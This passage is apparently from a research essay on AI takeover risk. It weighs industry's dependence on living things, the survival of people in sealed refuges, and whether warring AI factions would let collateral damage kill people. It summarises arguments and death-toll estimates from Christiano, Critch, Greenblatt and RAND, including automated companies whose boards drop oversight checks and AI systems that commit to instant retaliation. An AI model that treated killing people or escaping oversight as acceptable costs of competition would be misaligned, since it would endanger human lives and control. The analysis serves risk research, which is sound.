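The boundaries are therefore a poor guide to what would kill people. World grain harvests have more than tripled since 1961, partly because farmers used more land, water and fertiliser, while people were crossing most of the boundaries. But some of that growth used up groundwater and soil that will take centuries to recover. The boundaries are an even poorer guide to what would stop machines. Nitrogen pollution kills fish by using up the oxygen in water, but a power station beside the same water would keep running.

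### What industry takes from the ground and the sky

Quartz, copper, iron ore, limestone and uranium are mined from the ground, and sunlight and wind don't depend on living things. Coal, oil and gas formed from organisms that died millions of years ago. If every plant died tomorrow, known coal reserves would still last about 120 years at today's rate of use.

Living things cause some of industry's problems. Trees touching power lines in Ohio helped start the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In August 2025 jellyfish blocked the cooling intakes of the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and stopped four reactors. An algal bloom in the Persian Gulf closed several desalination plants in 2008 and 2009.

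Plants do protect some equipment, however. Their roots hold soil on hillsides and keep it out of rivers. The world's reservoirs already lose up to 1 per cent of their capacity to silt each year. If erosion became five times faster after the plants died, a reservoir now losing 1 per cent a year could lose half its capacity in ten years, leaving less water for generating electricity. Wind would also carry more dust onto solar panels and into air filters.

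### Wood, paper and resin

Industry uses a surprising amount of wood. To make silicon, workers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace, and the carbon pulls the oxygen out of the quartz:

SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO

The carbon used to make silicon comes from coal, coke or charcoal. Most furnaces also need about a tonne or more of wood chips for each tonne of silicon, to keep the hot mixture loose enough for gas to escape.

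Computer chips need only a tiny share of this silicon. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so the AI faction in the earlier example, which needed 1,300 wafers to replace its failed chips each year, would use about 170 kilograms of silicon a year in finished wafers. Even if purifying and sawing wasted four-fifths of the raw silicon, the wood needed to produce it would come from one or two large trees. Solar panels need far more silicon.

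| Biological material | Use | Substitute | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood chips and charcoal | Making silicon | Coal and coke, perhaps pressed into lumps | Operators would have to adjust their furnaces |
| Paper made from wood | Insulating the windings of large transformers | Paper made from aramid, a synthetic fibre | Several times the price |
| Rosin from pine trees | Cleaning metal during soldering | Synthetic resins | Little |
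| Wooden pallets and cardboard | Transport | Plastic and steel | Higher price, but reusable |

All of these substitutes already exist and can be made from oil, coal or metal. A factory that switched would still need time to test the new material, as chipmakers do when they change suppliers.

### Natural rubber

Natural rubber is harder to replace. It comes from latex, a milky liquid in the bark of the tropical tree *Hevea brasiliensis*. In *Natural rubber*, Puskas, Cornish and colleagues (2024) report that producers made 14.47 million tonnes of it in 2022, and call it irreplaceable in car and aircraft tyres, vibration dampers and some medical gloves. More than 50,000 products contain it, according to MITRE's *Is Natural Rubber the Next Critical Material to Challenge the U.S. Economy?* (2025).

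Natural rubber has very long, regular molecules. When the rubber stretches, they line up and form small crystals that stop cracks from growing. Most synthetic rubbers, which factories make from oil, do this less well or not at all. On landing, an aircraft tyre goes from standing still to more than 200 kilometres per hour almost instantly while carrying many tonnes.

| Tyre | Natural rubber |
|---|---|
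| Car | 15–20 per cent |
| Truck | 30–40 per cent |
| Aircraft | Nearly all of the tread |

The aircraft figure comes from *Fast Facts Sustainable Natural Rubber* (2025), in which USTMA, the American tyre makers' association, says that synthetic rubber cannot do the job. The figure covers only the tread, the part of the tyre that touches the runway. The other figures come from *Molecular Genetic Research and Genetic Engineering of Taraxacum kok-saghyz L.E. Rodin*, which also reports that natural rubber's share of all rubber rose from 30 per cent in 1981 to 42 per cent in 2013. Industry was therefore becoming more dependent on the tree, even though synthetic rubber had been available for decades.

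Relying on a single species also exposes the rubber supply to disease. A fungal disease called leaf blight makes it hard to grow the rubber tree on a large scale in its native South America, so most plantations are in Southeast Asia. ScienceBlog reports that disease destroyed 10 per cent of the world's rubber supply in 2019, and that direct flights between Brazil and China have raised the risk of leaf blight reaching Asia. The warning comes from Katrina Cornish, who develops competing rubber crops and so has an interest in people taking the danger seriously.

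The United States lost most of its natural rubber supply in 1942, when Japan captured most of the world's plantations. By 1945 American factories were making about 900,000 tonnes of synthetic rubber a year, up from almost none, but heavy truck tyres still needed some natural rubber. Puskas and colleagues estimate that the American government invested $11.1 billion in today's money in producing rubber at home. The Soviet Union made about 900 tonnes of rubber from "mountain gum", a wild plant from Kazakhstan.

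Researchers are again working on rubber from plants such as mountain gum and dandelions. Puskas and colleagues extracted rubber equal to 16 per cent of the dry weight of mountain gum roots, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for most rubber dandelions. One dandelion grown in water regrew its roots five weeks after harvest. The US Air Force is working with the tyre maker Goodyear and others to grow dandelions for aircraft tyres, according to its *AFRL teams with industry to expand alternative natural rubber supply*.

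An AI faction could grow such a crop in greenhouses, without forests, insects or healthy oceans. It could also stockpile rubber, which keeps for years in cool, dark storage, or use less of it by moving goods on ships and steel-wheeled trains. The giant trucks in open mines would be a bigger problem than aircraft, because their tyres can weigh 5 tonnes each and contain a lot of natural rubber.

### Testing arable land and drinking water

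Critch's claim that machines can do without arable land and drinking water needs some correction.

Machines don't need fertile soil, but they need space, and farmland is often flat, sunny and close to roads and power lines. A solar farm in a sunny place produces an average of about 100 kilowatts per hectare. A 1-gigawatt data centre would need 10,000 hectares of panels, an area that could feed about 50,000 people if it were used as cropland.

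Supplying all the electricity the world uses now would take about 35 million hectares of solar panels, an area equal to 2 per cent of the world's cropland. Covering all the cropland would produce about 45 times as much electricity as today. A machine economy that started at today's level and doubled its electricity use every year would need that much in under six years. It could use deserts first, so whether people lost their farmland would depend on which land was cheapest for the machines and whether anyone protected the fields.

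Machines that need fresh water can get it by desalinating seawater. Modern desalination plants use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre and charge roughly $0.60. A 1-gigawatt data centre cooled by evaporation uses about 36,000 cubic metres a day. Desalinating that much would take an average of about 5 megawatts, or 0.5 per cent of the data centre's power. Pumping the water to a site 1,000 metres above the sea would roughly double the energy. Fabs would also have to purify the water much further, as they already do with river water.

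The same plant could supply 720,000 people with 50 litres a day each for drinking, cooking and washing, using only about 7 watts per person. So if people had the plants and the power, desalination would solve the problem of drinking water for them with no more energy per litre than it uses for machines.

Growing food takes far more water than running data centres. Farmers use about 2,800 cubic kilometres a year for irrigation, about 70 per cent of all the fresh water people take from rivers, lakes and wells. Desalinating that much would use about 9,800 terawatt-hours a year, almost a third of the world's electricity. Wheat needs about a cubic metre of water per kilogram, so desalinated water would add about $600 to the cost of a tonne that normally sells for $200 to $250. If rivers and rain failed, a data centre near the coast could carry on almost unaffected, but most farms could not afford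 desalinated water.

### Industry's dependence on its workers

Machine industry today needs farmland and clean rivers because its workers depend on them. For example, workers still tap most rubber trees by hand, according to *Genome-Wide Identification and Expression Analysis of the REF Genes in 17 Species*, and about six million small farmers grow most of the crop. The farmers alone would need about 1.3 million tonnes of grain a year. They also need clean water and medicine, and they have families to look after. If their harvests failed, aircraft tyres would run short even if every tyre factory were intact.

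Stored grain could keep essential workers alive, but it would not replace the people who supply them with clothes, medicine and spare parts. A faction that poisoned a river basin could therefore lose its own factories months later.

Critch and Krueger expect this protection to disappear if companies run by AI become able to sustain and expand an economy without people. People would then lose their "trade leverage", since the companies would no longer need anything from them. The companies' waste and use of resources would become dangerous unless the leading ones agreed to protect the environment for people's sake. This reasoning is strong for fertile soil, fisheries and pollinators, because machine industry would gain almost nothing by preserving them. It is weaker for rivers and the climate, because hydroelectric dams need clear water and data centres need cool air. Even so, machines could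 tolerate far more damage to both than farmers could.

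## How long can people survive in sealed refuges?

Eight people lived for two years in a sealed building where they grew most of their own food, the longest anyone has done so, but they went hungry and needed extra oxygen. With stored food, reliable power and a large stock of spare parts, 100 people could probably last ten years in a sealed refuge, though nobody has tried. People can survive almost any hazard that machines can if machines make their air and water, but existing refuges could hold only a tiny share of humanity.

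### Air

In a closed room, carbon dioxide becomes dangerous before oxygen runs short, so a refuge needs a way to remove carbon dioxide sooner than it needs a supply of oxygen. A person breathes out about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, or 0.55 cubic metres. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026) gives 4 per cent as the level that is dangerous to life. With 10 cubic metres of air per person, a sealed room would reach that level in about 17 hours. Oxygen would take about 26 hours to fall to 14 per cent.

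Nuclear submarines distil seawater and split some of it into oxygen and hydrogen with electricity, while chemical scrubbers remove carbon dioxide. Making oxygen for a crew of 130 takes roughly 30 kilowatts, a tiny fraction of what the reactor produces. The reactor can run for decades, so food limits how long the crew can stay submerged, and they usually carry enough for about three months. HMS Warspite, a British submarine, stayed submerged for 111 days in 1982–83. British missile submarines have reportedly made patrols of more than six months in recent years.

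### The International Space Station

The space station turns urine, sweat and moisture from the crew's breath back into drinking water. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that the station now recovers about 98 per cent of its water, which is NASA's goal for long missions.

The International Space Station still needs deliveries. Ewert and Stromgren (2019), in *Astronaut Mass Balance for Long Duration Missions*, calculated that an astronaut needs 5.03 kilograms of water a day, including about 1 kilogram for making oxygen. Recycling could return 5.33 kilograms, because food contains water and the body makes more as it breaks food down. That included 0.47 kilograms from a reactor that combined exhaled carbon dioxide with hydrogen to make water. Contamination disabled the reactor in 2017, and the crew now vents the carbon dioxide into space. Without the reactor, recycling falls 0.17 kilograms short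 per person per day, and spacewalks, leaks and experiments increase the shortfall.

All the food and spare parts also come from Earth, on eight or nine cargo ships a year. In August 2023 a corroded sensor stopped the machine that extracts the last of the water from urine, and the machine's maker had to arrange for a rocket to carry up a replacement, according to *Brine Processor Assembly 2023-24*.

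### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2, a glass building in Arizona, is the largest sealed habitat ever built. Eight people lived there from 1991 to 1993 with a 2,500-square-metre farm, a small rainforest and a saltwater pool. The habitat used an average of 700 kilowatts of electricity, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*. That is about 88 kilowatts per person, even though the crops grew in sunlight.

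Over 16 months, the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 to 14.2 per cent. *A paradigm of fragile Earth in Priestley's bell jar* explains the two steps behind the loss. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen to break down organic matter and gave off carbon dioxide. The plants could have turned that gas back into oxygen, but the building's concrete absorbed much of it and locked it up as calcium carbonate:

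CO₂ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Oxygen loss in Biosphere 2, which stands almost 1,200 metres above sea level, left the crew breathing air like that at about 4,200 metres. The missing oxygen weighed roughly 14 tonnes, about four times what eight people breathe in 16 months, and the managers had to pump in extra oxygen.

A sealed building holds so little air compared with the Earth's atmosphere that a mistake about its soil can make the air unsafe within about a year.

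The farm supplied about four-fifths of the crew's food. The men lost about 18 per cent of their body weight and the women about 10 per cent. The crew split into two groups of four that hardly spoke to each other, but they kept the place running until the end.

### BIOS-3 and Lunar Palace

In 1972, Soviet scientists finished BIOS-3, a steel chamber of 315 cubic metres in Krasnoyarsk, Siberia. Crews of up to three lived in it for as long as 180 days. They grew wheat and vegetables under powerful xenon lamps and brought in about half of their food, including dried meat. The facility drew around 400 kilowatts.

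The most complete recycling so far took place in Lunar Palace 1, a facility at Beihang University in Beijing. Two groups of four volunteers took turns living there for 370 days, in stays of 60, 200 and 110 days. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* that the system recycled all the oxygen and water the volunteers used, and 98.2 per cent of all the materials they needed.

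The 98.2 per cent figure is by weight, and most of that weight is water. Each volunteer used about 18.6 kilograms of water a day. The plants provided only 73 per cent of the food by dry weight. The volunteers grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres and raised mealworms on the waste for protein.

Carbon dioxide rose after the crew changed, because the second group breathed out about 10 per cent more than the first. When the level passed 3,000 parts per million, it slowed the plants' growth, so even more built up. The researchers brought it down by changing the hours of light and slowing the fermentation of waste.

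They also cut the power for two to four hours at a time. Carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour and returned to normal within a day of the power coming back. At 300 parts per million an hour, carbon dioxide would take about three and a half days to reach 2.6 per cent, the space station's emergency limit. That is far longer than an AI server can run without cooling.

Not every long test was fully sealed. In a 180-day Chinese test with four people in 2016, operators let in outside air whenever oxygen fell below 19 per cent, according to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*.

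Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues (2025) say in *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems* that no official programme outside China is now working towards a fully closed habitat. NASA cancelled its own programme after 2004 and demolished the test building.

Recent American tests have been smaller or had other aims. In October 2025 one researcher spent two weeks in a sealed habitat at Biosphere 2 to measure how much carbon dioxide 144 dwarf pea plants absorbed, with the plants inside for only the first week (Hindustan Times' *In 2025, an Arizona researcher spent two weeks in Biosphere 2*). Four people finished a 378-day simulated Mars mission in Houston on 31 October 2026 (Republic World's *NASA’s Mars Mission Simulation Concludes as Four Crew Members Exit 378-Day Isolation*, 2026). They grew some crops, but the mission mainly tested how people cope with isolation,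 limited supplies and delayed messages.

### What 100 people would need for ten years

The table multiplies one person's daily needs by 100 people and 3,650 days. It assumes the refuge recycles water as well as the space station does.

| Need | One person | 100 people for ten years, stored food | 100 people for ten years, crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.89 kg a day | 325 tonnes, made from water | Made by the plants |
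| Water | 5.03 kg a day | 62 tonnes, to replace losses | Very little |
| Food | 2.39 kg a day, with packaging | 870 tonnes | A reserve in case harvests fail |
| Electricity | 2.3 kW, or 20 kW with crops | 230 kW | 2,000 kW |
| Growing area | 40–50 m², if growing all food | None | 4,000–5,000 m² |

Without any recycling, the 100 people would need 1,840 tonnes of water.

The oxygen, water and food figures come from Ewert and Stromgren. The figure for growing area comes from *Supplemental Food Production With Plants* (2021), a review of NASA's research. It fits the results from Lunar Palace in Beijing, which had 30 square metres per person and grew 73 per cent of the food. Growing all of it would have taken about 41 square metres each.

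NASA's *Life Support Baseline Values and Assumptions Document* (2018) gives the space station's average electricity use as 5.31 kilowatts for life support and 8.72 for temperature control. Together, that is about 2.3 kilowatts per person for a crew of six.

Lamps for crops take much more. Good LEDs produce about 3 micromoles of light per joule (a micromole is a fixed number of light particles). Lunar Palace gave its crops up to 800 micromoles per square metre per second. Lighting 50 square metres that brightly, day and night, would take:

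800 / 3 × 50 ≈ 13,300 watts

Removing the lamps' heat might take another 4 kilowatts. Adding the 2.3 kilowatts for life support brings the total to about 20 kilowatts per person, close to the earlier estimate of 25 kilowatts for vegetables under lamps. This total is probably too low, since Biosphere 2 used more than four times as much per person and BIOS-3 more than six times. At 20 kilowatts each, 100 people would need 2 megawatts, about as much as 16 racks of Nvidia's recent AI servers.

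Ten years is short enough that stored food would be the simpler choice. The 870 tonnes would fill about 35 lorries, and dry grain and beans would weigh only about a quarter as much. Grain sealed away from oxygen can keep for decades. Vitamins don't last as well, and O’Sullivan and colleagues cite a study in which several had degraded after three years in storage. Growing less than 5 square metres of salad and vegetables, as NASA's researchers suggest for early space missions, could replace some of the lost vitamins.

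Power is harder to supply. Producing 230 kilowatts for ten years with diesel generators would use about 14,000 tonnes of oxygen, more than 40 times what the people would breathe. The engines would have to draw air from outside, so a sealed refuge would need a nuclear reactor, underground heat or a cable to a power station that still worked.

### Bunkers and islands

Most bunkers are built for much shorter stays. Switzerland has shelter places for nearly all of its nine million people, but the shelters rely on filtered outside air and are meant for days or weeks. The American government built a bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia to house about 1,100 members of Congress and staff, with food for 60 days.

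Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, argue that the best refuges would be isolated, self-sufficient and independent of conditions on the surface. They name food and waste as the main difficulties.

An island can hold millions of people, though it isn't sealed. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared countries that might close their borders and keep a technological society going. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Australia scored 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58. New Zealand's response to Covid-19 supports the idea that islands can serve as refuges. The country closed its border in March 2020, and by the end of 2021 the disease had killed only about 50 of its five million people. But a faster-spreading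 disease could arrive before a government acted.

Boyd and Wilson later studied nuclear winter and found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu were the most resilient islands. Even if New Zealand, which closed its only oil refinery in 2022, planted enough hardy crops to feed itself, it would struggle without imported fuel and machine parts.

| Refuge | How long it could last | What it protects against | Main weakness |
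|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear submarine | Three to six months | Fallout, bad air, heat, disease | Food |
| Public shelter | Days to weeks | Fallout | Food and water |
| Stocked bunker with its own power | Perhaps ten years or more | Fallout, bad air, heat, disease, failed harvests | Spare parts |
| Sealed habitat with crops | Two years so far | The same | Power and spare parts |
| Remote island | Decades, at a lower standard of living | Disease, distant fallout, failed harvests | Imports, and any change to the whole atmosphere |

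How long a hazard lasts matters as much as how deadly it is. Fallout fades within months and a severe nuclear winter within about ten years, so a well-stocked refuge could outlast both. It could outlast centuries of extreme heat or a lasting change in the air only if its occupants could build new machines.

Some researchers conclude that most catastrophes are either too small or too large for refuges to matter, according to *Islands as refuges for surviving*. After a smaller disaster, far more people would survive outside the refuges than in them. After a larger one, the occupants would have nowhere to go when their supplies ran out. Refuges would therefore prevent extinction only in cases between these two, such as a famine that killed nearly everyone but ended within ten years.

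### How many people it takes to start again

If almost everyone else died, the survivors would need enough genetic variety to avoid the harm from inbreeding. In each generation, a group loses about 1/(2N) of its variety, where N is its effective population. This is usually well below the actual number of people because some have many children and others have none. A group with an effective population of 10 would keep only 60 per cent of its variety after ten generations, or about 250 years. A group of 50 would keep 90 per cent, and a group of 500 would keep 99 per cent.

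A common rule in conservation biology sets the minimum effective population at 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term. If the effective population is a third of the actual population, a refuge would need at least 150 people for the short term and 1,500 for the long term.

Other estimates range from about 100 to more than 40,000:

- In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a space voyage lasting 6,300 years and found that 98 people would be enough, if strict rules governed who had children together.
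- In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti put the minimum for a settlement on Mars at 110, based on the work needed to keep it going.
- In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 for an interstellar voyage, to allow for epidemics and other disasters.

Small groups have sometimes done well without any plan. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship Bounty settled on Pitcairn Island with 18 Polynesians. Ten years later only one of the men was alive, but by 1856 the island had 193 people. The islanders had fertile land, fresh air and fish, which survivors of a ruined planet might not have.

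Maintaining modern technology takes far more people than avoiding inbreeding does. A hundred people could not make their own chips, medicines or water filters. They would have to live on stored supplies until they could farm outdoors, and after that they would have to live with much simpler tools.

### What could defeat a refuge

Spare parts would probably run out before anything else. If a refuge had 100 essential devices and each failed once every five years on average, its occupants would have to make about 200 repairs in ten years. They could do many of these by hand, an advantage over an unattended data centre. But they would have to guess in advance which parts to store, whereas outside suppliers were available in every experiment described here.

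Sealed refuges also have too little space for most people. The world's roughly 150 nuclear submarines carry perhaps 17,000 people, or about one person in 500,000. Sheltering everyone in stocked bunkers for 100 people would take 80 million of them. Islands hold far more, but people elsewhere could not all move there, and the islands' farms could not feed them if they did.

Refuges also protect people much better from collateral damage than from deliberate attack. Builders and suppliers know where a bunker is. The one under the Greenbrier stayed secret for about 30 years, until the Washington Post described it in 1992 and the government closed it. An enemy can find an island on any map. Missile submarines are much harder to find, but they have to return to port for food.

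## Would AI factions at war accept damage that kills people?

AI factions at war might accept damage that kills people if they thought that sparing them would mean losing the war. An AI civilisation without rivals could keep the Earth habitable while giving up almost nothing, but a faction at war could lose everything by falling a few weeks behind. Factions would still have reasons to hold back, above all their need for human workers, but none of these reasons protects everyone or lasts indefinitely. No such war has happened, so any estimate of its death toll is a guess.

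### The price of keeping people alive

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend, estimated what an AI would gain by letting people die. He was replying to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued that an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them all.

Christiano accepted that industry growing at full speed would wreck the human habitat and kill many people, but he guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI civilisation by only about a month. The Sun will shine for roughly another 5 billion years, or 60 billion months, so a civilisation that planned to use its light for that long would lose almost nothing from such a delay. He put the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the total.

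A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend more than that on things they barely care about. So even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could outweigh the gain from killing them, and Christiano thought the main question was whether an AI would have that preference. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but he expected it to build an altered version that suited it better and let the original people die.

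### What a delay costs in a war

Rivals change this calculation, because reaching a resource a few days sooner adds almost nothing to what all AI systems will eventually own but can give one of them a much larger share. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, because the systems might need to grow fast, or take resources from people, to win.

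How much a few days matter depends on how quickly the factions grow. Suppose two factions are equal, and one stops growing for a while to protect people. The table shows the size of the faction that paused, relative to its rival, at the end of the pause.

| Time a faction takes to double in size | After a 3-day pause | After a 30-day pause |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3 per cent growth a year) | Almost 100% | 99.8% |
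| 1 year | 99% | 94% |
| 1 month | 93% | 50% |
| 1 week | 74% | 5% |

If the economy grew at today's rate, a faction could pause for a month and lose very little. Christiano's argument therefore only works if growth is very fast or the war is so evenly balanced that a small lead would decide it. Nobody knows whether machine industry could double in a month. Human workers took years to build TSMC's first Arizona fab, but machines might build faster.

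Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he was right, the winner would soon have no rival pressuring it to act fast, and people's survival would depend on whether it cared about them at all.

### Would an AI let its own owners starve?

In Critch's 2021 story, automated companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In a long exchange with Critch, Christiano asked why this would happen if each company's AI served its owners. The machines in the story still get their factories and electricity, so if the owners were running out of food, AI systems that served them should work just as hard to secure food.

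Critch answered that the AI systems would fail to bargain with one another. At first, each company's board regularly checks that its automated chief executive is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board drops them to keep up with competitors. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they don't reach an agreement. The companies cooperate on simple goals such as producing more, but fail to do so on harder ones such as keeping people safe.

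Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting from what the owner really wants is misaligned. In his view, building AI systems that reliably serve their owners would prevent most of the danger, because such systems could negotiate on their owners' behalf.

They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95 per cent of income while everyone else saves 99 per cent. He said the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the share would fall by only about 30 per cent. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he thought ruthless groups could gain an early lead through many advantages, each too small to alarm a regulator.

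Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of governments control most of the world's economy and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that a conflict was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.

Another participant described how such a war could start anyway. Leaders put AI systems in charge of military decisions because the systems do well at other tasks. The systems commit to retaliating instantly, sincerely believing that this will deter attack, and then fight too fast for anyone to stop them. Shulman thought that an AI powerful enough to do this job would probably foresee the danger. That is less reassuring if several AI systems each foresee it but none can safely disarm first.

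Critch put the chance that competing cultures would race each other to human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI at about 3 per cent. He and Christiano came closest to agreeing about war. Christiano called war one of the most obvious ways for competition to do harm, and said researchers should think about treaties that could prevent it.

### Guesses at the death toll

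Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, put numbers on these arguments in his 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Assuming that misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power, he guessed that about half of the people alive would die, on average over the possible outcomes, and that the chance of human extinction was about 25 per cent. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

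| Cause of death | Guess about deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of machine industry | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| AI systems that want people dead | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die in expectation | 5% |

Only the first row concerns collateral damage. Greenblatt thought it 85 per cent likely that the AI systems would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from their own concern or from a hope of trading with others who cared. He gave a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the motive exists and is enough.

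Greenblatt listed war, or something close to it, among the cases in which a slight motive to keep people alive would fail. Several AI systems would be racing to expand their industries without being able to coordinate, and any that tried to keep people alive would lose a substantial share of its resources. He gave no separate estimate for this case, but he saw about a 30 per cent chance that AI systems would care strongly about people's survival. If a race cancelled every slight motive, people would probably depend on that chance alone.

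AI systems could wreck the Earth and still keep people in shelters, as Redwood Research points out, so the condition about cost matters. Based on figures from the International Space Station, recycling air and water takes about 2.3 kilowatts per person, or 18 terawatts for eight billion people. That is more than five times as much electricity as the world now generates, and growing their food under lamps would multiply the 18 terawatts almost ninefold. Early in a war, no faction could supply that much power. Sheltering 10,000 people would take only 23 megawatts before counting food, about as much as a modest data centre. A faction with a weak concern for people could therefore use relatively little power to prevent extinction while letting almost everyone die.

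A critic named Levin thought such halfway outcomes were unlikely because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He added that societies tend to hold up under attack until their hospitals, power grids and armies fail together, and then collapse. He compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

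Levin gave a 63 per cent chance that AI would kill less than 1 per cent of people, a 29 per cent chance of extinction or something very near it, and an 8 per cent chance of something in between. Those figures include futures in which AI doesn't take over. If AI did take over, he expected about 89 per cent of people to die.

His argument is strongest for one AI fighting all of humanity. Two factions of similar strength would be busy fighting each other, and each might want human allies. The damage could also reach people through failed harvests, which normally kill only part of a population. In the Rutgers team's estimates, for example, a regional nuclear war could starve billions of people without coming close to killing everyone.

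### Could it happen by accident?

Michael Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate climate change, starting from the hypothesis that no scenario would clearly threaten human extinction.

- *Nuclear war.* Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that even all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would most likely leave survivors. They could not hit everyone directly or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
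- *Disease.* A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. The team could not rule out extinction, but an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- *Climate change.* Carbon dioxide alone would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet too hot for people.

Vermeer concluded that none of these could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that, for climate change, his team reasoned that anyone heating the planet on that scale would have to hide it from human observers. This assumes that people could still stop it. If AI factions controlled the factories and the land around them, they would not need to hide anything, and a lethal change could be a by-product of a war effort that nobody could interrupt.

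The team studied extinction and set aside smaller disasters, so its findings don't rule out a war that killed billions. The Sociable also quotes its warning that a society reduced by one disaster would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A long war between factions could cause a series of disasters.

A Dutch group that campaigns on extinction risk replied to RAND within about a month. Its main objection was that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction slowly, by any method. The group also objected that RAND had considered only three methods, and that a more capable AI might find others.

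One reader defended RAND's deliberately limited scope, and said that losing control would not make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. But the Rotterdam example weakens the RAND conclusion in one respect, because damage that people could normally prevent or repair becomes much more dangerous once they have surrendered. The example also shows that a war can end long before it kills most of the losing side, if the losers can surrender and the winner wants them alive.

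### The need for human workers

As Cotra argued, AI systems that still rely on human workers would fail without them, and researchers at RAND reached the same judgement. This dependence would give a faction good reason to protect its own workers, but not people in general. Ten thousand people, about one in 800,000 of the world's population, could keep a large coal plant and its mines running. The faction would also have no reason to protect its rival's workers, whose deaths would help it win.

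The restraint ends when machine industry can maintain itself, and Cotra's and Lee's estimates of when that will be differ by decades. In a short war, the restraint could fail sooner. Even if 9 per cent of a data centre's chips failed each year, which is the high estimate, it would lose less than 1 per cent in a month. A faction with stored fuel that expected to win within weeks might decide that it could find or train new workers afterwards. If the war lasted longer than it expected, its machines would stop, but only after the people had died.

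### Shared factories and power lines

Rival factions would probably depend on the same few suppliers, such as ASML and TSMC. Destroying a fab or power grid that both sides use would hurt the attacker too. Sparing the grid would also preserve power for water pumps and hospitals.

Farms and fisheries get no such protection, since no faction's machines need them. People who live beside a target are also unprotected. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that data centres may be in cities, so an attack on them could kill a great many residents.

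Mutual dependence weakens once one side stockpiles spares or builds its own supply chain. It can also break down at the end of a war, when a faction that is about to lose has nothing left to protect and may destroy the fabs rather than leave them to the winner.

### Bargaining instead of fighting

War destroys things that both sides want, so a deal is usually available that leaves both better off. Goldstein, a philosopher, uses the standard model of this idea. Call everything in dispute 1. War destroys a share d of it, and faction A has a chance p of winning the rest. The two sides can then expect:

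A: p × (1 − d)

B: (1 − p) × (1 − d)

If each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources they are fighting over, each would get 40 per cent of the original total on average by fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40 per cent.

Deals can fail when the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose each faction thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. If war would destroy 20 per cent of what they are fighting over, each expects to get 48 per cent of it by fighting, and they can still settle because those shares add up to 96 per cent. If war would destroy only 2 per cent, each expects about 59 per cent, and no split satisfies both because the shares add up to about 118 per cent.

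The share d counts only losses that the factions care about. If they don't care about people, a war that killed billions but left the machines running would have a low d. Hardening machines against heat, dust and fallout would then lower d further and make war more likely in this model.

Goldstein adds two other ways for bargains to fail. The first is a shift in power. If one side is gaining power faster, the other knows today's deal will not hold and may attack while it still has a chance. He expects jumps in AI ability to cause sudden shifts in power. A deal over an AI's right to improve itself is especially hard to reach, because any concession changes the balance of power.

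The second is the lack of obvious limits that both sides would respect. Armies have often spared cities and avoided poison gas because each side had something similar to lose. Goldstein applies this to a war between AI and humanity, in which AI systems might have no civilians for people to threaten in return. Two AI factions would have more in common, since both would own data centres and power stations, which they could agree to spare. But neither would have a reason to ask the other to spare crops or drinking water unless it cared about the people who needed them.

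### Concern for people

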